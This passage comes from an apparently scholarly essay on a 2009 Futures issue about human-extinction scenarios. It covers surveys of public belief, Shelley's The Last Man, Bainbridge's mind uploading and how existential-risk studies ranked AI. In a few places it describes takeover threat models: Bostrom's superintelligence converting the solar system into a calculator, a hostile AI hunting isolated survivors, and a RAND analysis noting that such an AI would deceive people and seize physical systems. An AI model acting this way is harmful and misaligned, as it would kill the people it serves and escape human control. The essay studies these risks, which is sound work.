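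| Coleman and colleagues | 251 Americans, 2024 | How likely extinction is | 100 years | Median answer about 5% |
| UBC Psychology | 1,409 Americans, published 2026 | Whether the world will end | Own lifetime | Nearly a third said yes |
| Jain | 3,008 registered US voters, 2026 | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | None reported | 27% said it is likely |

The table's figures are not comparable enough to show a trend. Nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, about ten times the share of Tonn's respondents who apparently expected extinction within a century. But Billet explained in an interview carried by LatestLY that only some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction. Others mean the collapse of civilisation, or a transformation that may lead to a utopia.

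*The Argument*'s question is narrower than Tonn's in one way, because it covers only one cause of extinction. Anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction must also expect extinction, so at least 27 per cent of the same voters would have said yes to Tonn's question if they had answered consistently. That is compatible with Tonn's 45 per cent but does not confirm it.

The choice of average also affects the comparison. Coleman and colleagues' median of 5 per cent seems to show far less pessimism than Randle and Eckersley's result, but a minority of Coleman and colleagues' participants gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 15 per cent in the 2024 sample and 20 per cent in one from 2022. Randle and Eckersley's mean was 25 per cent, so the two studies disagree less than the table suggests.

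People's estimates are also easy to change. In another of Coleman and colleagues' studies, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among those who had not taken the lesson. Learning about expected value should not change anyone's view of how likely extinction is, so many of the estimates were probably not firm beliefs.

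Expecting extinction does not seem to make people treat it as urgent. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Coleman and colleagues asked how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median American answer in 2022 was 30 per cent. Someone could give that answer and still find a much smaller risk unacceptable, but it is far above Tonn's limit of 10⁻²⁰. There is still little research on this. ORI plans nationally representative surveys for *The End of the World*, a 2025–2028 project funded by the US National Science Foundation, which it describes as the first systematic study of public responses to human extinction.

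### A novel as a scenario

Tonn and Conrad suggest that writing scenarios could help people imagine the future. Novelists were doing this long before futures studies existed. *A literary human extinction scenario* (Tonn and Tonn, 2009) discusses Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*. It summarises the book, assesses its relationship to present-day futures studies, and uses it to introduce the older history of apocalyptic writing.

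The story takes place in the late twenty-first century. A plague spreads around the world, governments fail, and a group of English survivors sets out for the Alps. Some of them fall under the control of a false prophet on the way. By the time the plague dies out, the narrator, Lionel Verney, knows of only three other survivors. One, a child, dies of typhus, and the other two drown in a storm at sea. The book ends with Verney alone and about to sail in search of others, so humanity is not strictly extinct by the last page.

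Like the contributors to *Futures*, Shelley had to find a way to kill the last survivors. In her novel, she uses ordinary misfortunes. This is believable for four people travelling together, though she leaves open whether other groups exist.

Moynihan considers Shelley's book the first proper depiction of a catastrophe in which humans die out and the rest of nature carries on, although Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had published a story about a last man in 1805. In older stories of apocalypse, the end of the world always had a moral or religious meaning. The 2009 scenarios assume that the world could go on without humans.

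A novel can also show how people behave as their numbers fall, including who flees, who takes charge and whom frightened people follow. Seidel's scenario depends on such behaviour, which a list of physical events would leave out. But a human narrator must live long enough to tell the story, so a slow decline is much easier to write than a sudden end.

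## Artificial intelligence in the issue, and its place in existential-risk studies

### Machines in the 2009 papers

Most of the contributors to the *Futures* issue wrote about familiar threats. A machine-written summary of Tonn and MacGregor's introduction lists nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions. No abstract in the issue describes a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes extinction.

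A paper can mention AI in passing without including it in the abstract. Coates covers a wide range of threats, so AI could appear in that paper, and the first block of events in Tonn and MacGregor's scenario could include almost anything that kills many people quickly. But if either paper had treated AI as a main threat, AI would probably appear in its abstract.

Morgan comes closest to discussing a dangerous machine, in describing the "automated" alert systems that launch on warning relies on. Those systems are dangerous because they can make mistakes, whereas researchers who worry about AI usually fear a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

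### Bainbridge's way out

Advanced technology has a larger role in the issue as a possible rescue. Bainbridge's last resort against low fertility is "evolving into something that is no longer human". The abstract does not say what that would be, but the paper cites *Mind Children*, a 1988 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would succeed humans and that people might move their minds into them.

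*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) compares the progress of robots with animal evolution. The best computer-controlled robots of the time were like simple invertebrates, and Moravec thought a thousandfold increase in computing power could produce machines that sensed and moved like reptiles within the decade. Robots that eventually matched humans would be a "worthy successor" to humanity or humanity itself in a new form, depending on one's point of view.

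Bainbridge, a sociologist, was more interested in transferring particular people. Bainbridge (2006) distinguishes mapping the connections between a person's neurons from recording the person's behaviour. For the behavioural method, people would spend several days at a centre where technicians would test them, watch them in varied conditions and give them questionnaires with hundreds of items. Bainbridge imagined sending the data by spacecraft or radio to a distant planet and reviving the recorded personality there in a robot, a genetically engineered organism or an information system.

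A year later, in *Converging technologies and human destiny*, Bainbridge (2007) combined this enthusiasm for technology with the worry about birth rates. He argued that falling fertility, secularisation and the breakdown of the family are signs that Western civilisation is starting to collapse, and that caution about new technology is therefore pointless. He proposed a new civilisation, based on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, that should spread to other stars. The successors he had in mind in 2009 therefore probably included machine minds, along with engineered bodies.

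The proposal would solve the arithmetic of low fertility. At 1.5 children per woman, the generations would still shrink by a factor of 0.714, but if nobody died they would add up instead of replacing each other:

1 + 0.714 + 0.714² + 0.714³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.714) ≈ 3.5

The population would grow towards three and a half times the size of the first generation and then level off, without any rise in the birth rate.

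It is much less clear that the survivors would be people. A computer that answers questions as a dead person would have answered them might have no experiences. In that case, Bainbridge's robots would preserve a detailed record of humanity after everyone had died. There is a stronger case that a copy of the whole brain would be the same person, but philosophers disagree about that too.

Even if the transfer worked perfectly, the biological species could still disappear. Tonn's 2007 definition would count engineered successors as human survival. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a change of species is not automatically a disaster. But a galaxy full of questionnaire results might fall into his category of "shrieks", posthuman futures that achieve only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.

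The 2007 paper also suggests that Bainbridge was worried about more than extinction. *Bainbridge, Converging Technologies and Human Destiny* (Shores, 2009), a reader's summary, notes that religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular parents. If those children keep their parents' habits, the human species will survive, but secular scientific culture may not. Becoming posthuman then looks more like a way to save that culture than the species.

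### AI in Bostrom's list and the Oxford survey

Other researchers had already put AI near the top of their lists of risks. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked possible "bangs", sudden disasters that end intelligent life, roughly by how probable he thought they were. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion. The table shows where the 2009 scenarios would fall in his ranking.

| Place in Bostrom's list | Cause | Scenario in the 2009 issue |
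|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | None in the abstracts |
| 2 | Nuclear war | Morgan |
| 3 | Somebody shuts down the computer simulation we live in | None in the abstracts |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | None in the abstracts |
| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | Carpenter and Bishop |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Carpenter and Bishop |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Morgan; Jones |
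| Excluded as too unlikely | Gradual loss of fertility | Bainbridge |

A superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its goal leaves out everything else people care about and it has enough power to pursue that goal, not because it hates anyone.

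Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential-risk studies, Beard and Torres (2024) say the book groups threats into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. In his chapter on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky warns readers not to assume that a machine would have human motives. The book also has chapters on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids, so the Oxford group shared most of the concerns in *Futures* and added AI, nanotechnology and some exotic physics.

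At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report these medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. The figure comes from an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so it is weak evidence about the true risk. *The future of humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) points to a similar bias in books on the subject, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write them.

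For AI, the median estimate for extinction was the same as the one for a billion deaths. Participants seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone, although medians can hide a lot of variation. For nanotechnology weapons, the figure for extinction was half the figure for a billion deaths.

AI might differ from hazards such as droughts and diseases because it could search for survivors. If twenty isolated groups each face an independent 90 per cent risk of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is only about 12 per cent. But if a single hostile AI is hunting all of them, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it can find and kill isolated groups, the chance of extinction is close to 90 per cent, because an AI that can kill one group can probably kill the others.

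### Why the two groups chose different causes

Many of the Oxford researchers had come to the subject through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Beard and Torres think this shaped the early field. Its members hoped for superintelligence and molecular manufacturing, and as they thought more about the benefits, they saw the dangers more clearly.

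Tonn came to the study of human extinction through ecology and energy policy. The official record of Tonn and MacGregor's scenario lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory as the research organisation and the US government's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy as the sponsor. That may only reflect the laboratory's contract, since the office is unlikely to have commissioned a story in which the last human suffocates. Still, someone working in that setting would have thought about the atmosphere far more often than about artificial intelligence.

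Background cannot fully explain this, because Bainbridge shared many of the transhumanists' hopes but drew the opposite conclusion about caution. The two groups also learned different things from the past. Carpenter and Bishop studied earlier mass extinctions for clues to a future one, and nothing in the fossil record would suggest AI as a cause. Bostrom reasoned that natural hazards were unlikely to wipe us out soon, because humans had survived eruptions and impacts for tens of thousands of years, and that the greater danger came from things humans had only just introduced.

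Bostrom's argument is a good reason to worry less about asteroids, but it does not show that AI is more dangerous than industrial warming, because both are new.

The scenario format probably mattered as well. A scenario has to explain how each step leads to the next, and Goux-Baudiment allowed only things that people already knew about, at least in theory. Nobody in 2009 could describe in detail how a superintelligent machine would work, so a writer would have had to invent the most important step. Bostrom's list could cover such a machine in a single paragraph. He also warned of a "good-story bias", in which people dismiss a dull scenario as too far-fetched because more exciting ones come to mind easily. Killer machines and chains of disasters both make good stories, so this bias could have affected either group.

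### AI among extinction risks today

AI now usually ranks at or near the top of lists of existential risks, together with engineered disease. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, three times his figure for engineered pandemics. Both figures are his own judgements, and they include futures in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential.

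Researchers have since looked more closely at how AI could cause extinction in the strict sense. The RAND team that studied deliberate extinction in 2025 concluded that it would be extremely difficult for an AI to cause, though they could not rule it out. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal and gain control of important physical systems. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead.

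*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, is similarly cautious. Research on accidents and linked infrastructure shows how local failures can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible. The paper therefore calls for separate evidence on what would start the failure, what would spread it, what might stop it, how survivors would fare, and why they could never rebuild.

Someone can also give AI priority while thinking that nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Beard and Torres explain that many of its members concentrate on AI because they think extra work on it would achieve more than extra work on nuclear weapons or climate change, which already receive far more attention.

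Ranking AI highly as an extinction risk is reasonable, since AI is one of the few proposed causes that could deliberately pursue survivors. But the ranking relies heavily on argument, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often this would happen.

### Earlier and later collections

The 2009 issue followed a similar 2003 issue of *World Futures*, which Seidel had used to call for a new discipline. Baum's 2011 bibliography lists four papers from the 2003 issue, including one by John Herz on human survival.

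Baum compiled the list partly to bring together a scattered literature and partly to answer people who thought there was hardly any. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote thirteen of the entries and Tonn eleven, so anyone who learned about the field from this list in 2011 would have thought them comparably important writers. The list omits Bainbridge's paper, perhaps because Baum left out most work on single threats, although he included Jones's paper on warming. He may instead have overlooked Bainbridge's paper, and he asked readers to send in anything he had missed.

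Tonn and Baum edited another special issue of *Futures* in 2015. GCRI's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* lists the 2008 book and the 2009 issue as earlier collections and describes the new one as more practical. In the introduction, Baum and Tonn observe that most research had dealt with the moral importance, probability and nature of the threats, and that people also needed to know what to do about them.

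Several of the 2015 papers are about how to keep the last survivors alive. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce propose feeding people food made from trees, other biomass or fossil fuels if the sun is blocked or crops fail. Baum and two colleagues argue that isolated refuges could help if they met certain design criteria, whereas Nick Beckstead doubts that refuges are worth the cost compared with other measures. Two papers discuss AI. One connects it to the idea that we live in a simulation, and the other reviews Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

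In 2019, the journal *Foresight* published ten papers from a 2017 research programme in Gothenburg. Häggström and Rhodes (2019), in *Guest editorial*, say that three deal specifically with AI, including one that argues against a very rapid machine takeover. They call the 2008 Oxford conference and its book a landmark but do not mention the 2009 issue. Other papers in the collection would have fitted well in *Futures*, such as a study of islands as refuges and Karin Kuhlemann's paper on slow, "unsexy" risks connected with overpopulation.

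Tonn kept working on extinction throughout this period, partly with Stiefel. Tonn's 2021 book, *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction*, argues that societies should assess existential risks together and plan for millennia ahead. Tonn's work on the distant future, which includes the special issue and the 2025 article on medicine, spans more than 25 years.

### Did the issue shape the field?

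Beard and Torres, in the best-known account of the field's history, never mention the 2009 issue. They date existential-risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and follow it through transhumanism, effective altruism and a more recent interest in how global systems fail. They cite Tonn only in a note, for the 2013 paper with Stiefel on methods of estimation.

Authors who write on the same subjects have missed it too. Swanson and Tayman write in their introduction that nobody has made a predictive study of human extinction, and they list Bostrom, the judge Richard Posner and others among those who treat it as merely possible. They do not list Bainbridge, whose 2009 paper is the obvious predecessor of a study of human extinction through low birth rates.

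Researchers still make modest use of some of the papers. Tonn's survey has probably been the most useful, because anyone who asks the public about extinction needs earlier results for comparison. Randle and Eckersley discussed it in 2015, and Coleman and colleagues were apparently still using its figures in 2026. Pérez summarised Morgan's scenarios for Spanish readers in 2021. Tonn and Tonn, one of whom edited the issue, cited Bainbridge on fertility in 2025.

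A stronger case for the issue's influence rests on the field's later interest in interacting harms. Earlier researchers mostly sorted risks by their main cause, such as an asteroid or a virus, and looked for ways to prevent them. Beard and Torres describe how later researchers began to study the weaknesses that turn a shock into a catastrophe. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge, for example, ask which critical systems a threat would damage, how the damage would spread worldwide, and why people would fail to stop it. Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues point out that even a small shock can bring down a society that is already vulnerable. Tonn and MacGregor's scenario had relied on the same idea, with survivors weakened by the loss of their technology.

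The 2009 issue may not have influenced later work that shares its ideas. Beard and Torres trace this approach to disaster studies, environmental science and a 2014 paper by Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh. Baum knew the 2009 issue, having listed most of its contents three years before that paper, so he may have brought some of its ideas into the field. But *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, had already used a computer model to study how population, pollution and resources affect each other. Researchers in 2009 and 2014 could both have drawn on that tradition independently.

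On this evidence, the issue was mostly peripheral to the field. A few people working on the same questions knew of it, above all Baum, and it gave later researchers a survey to compare with their own. The Oxford group also had advantages that had little to do with the quality of its arguments. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Beard and Torres describe how effective altruism later brought money and new researchers to it and to other centres. The 2009 issue does not seem to have led to any research centre.
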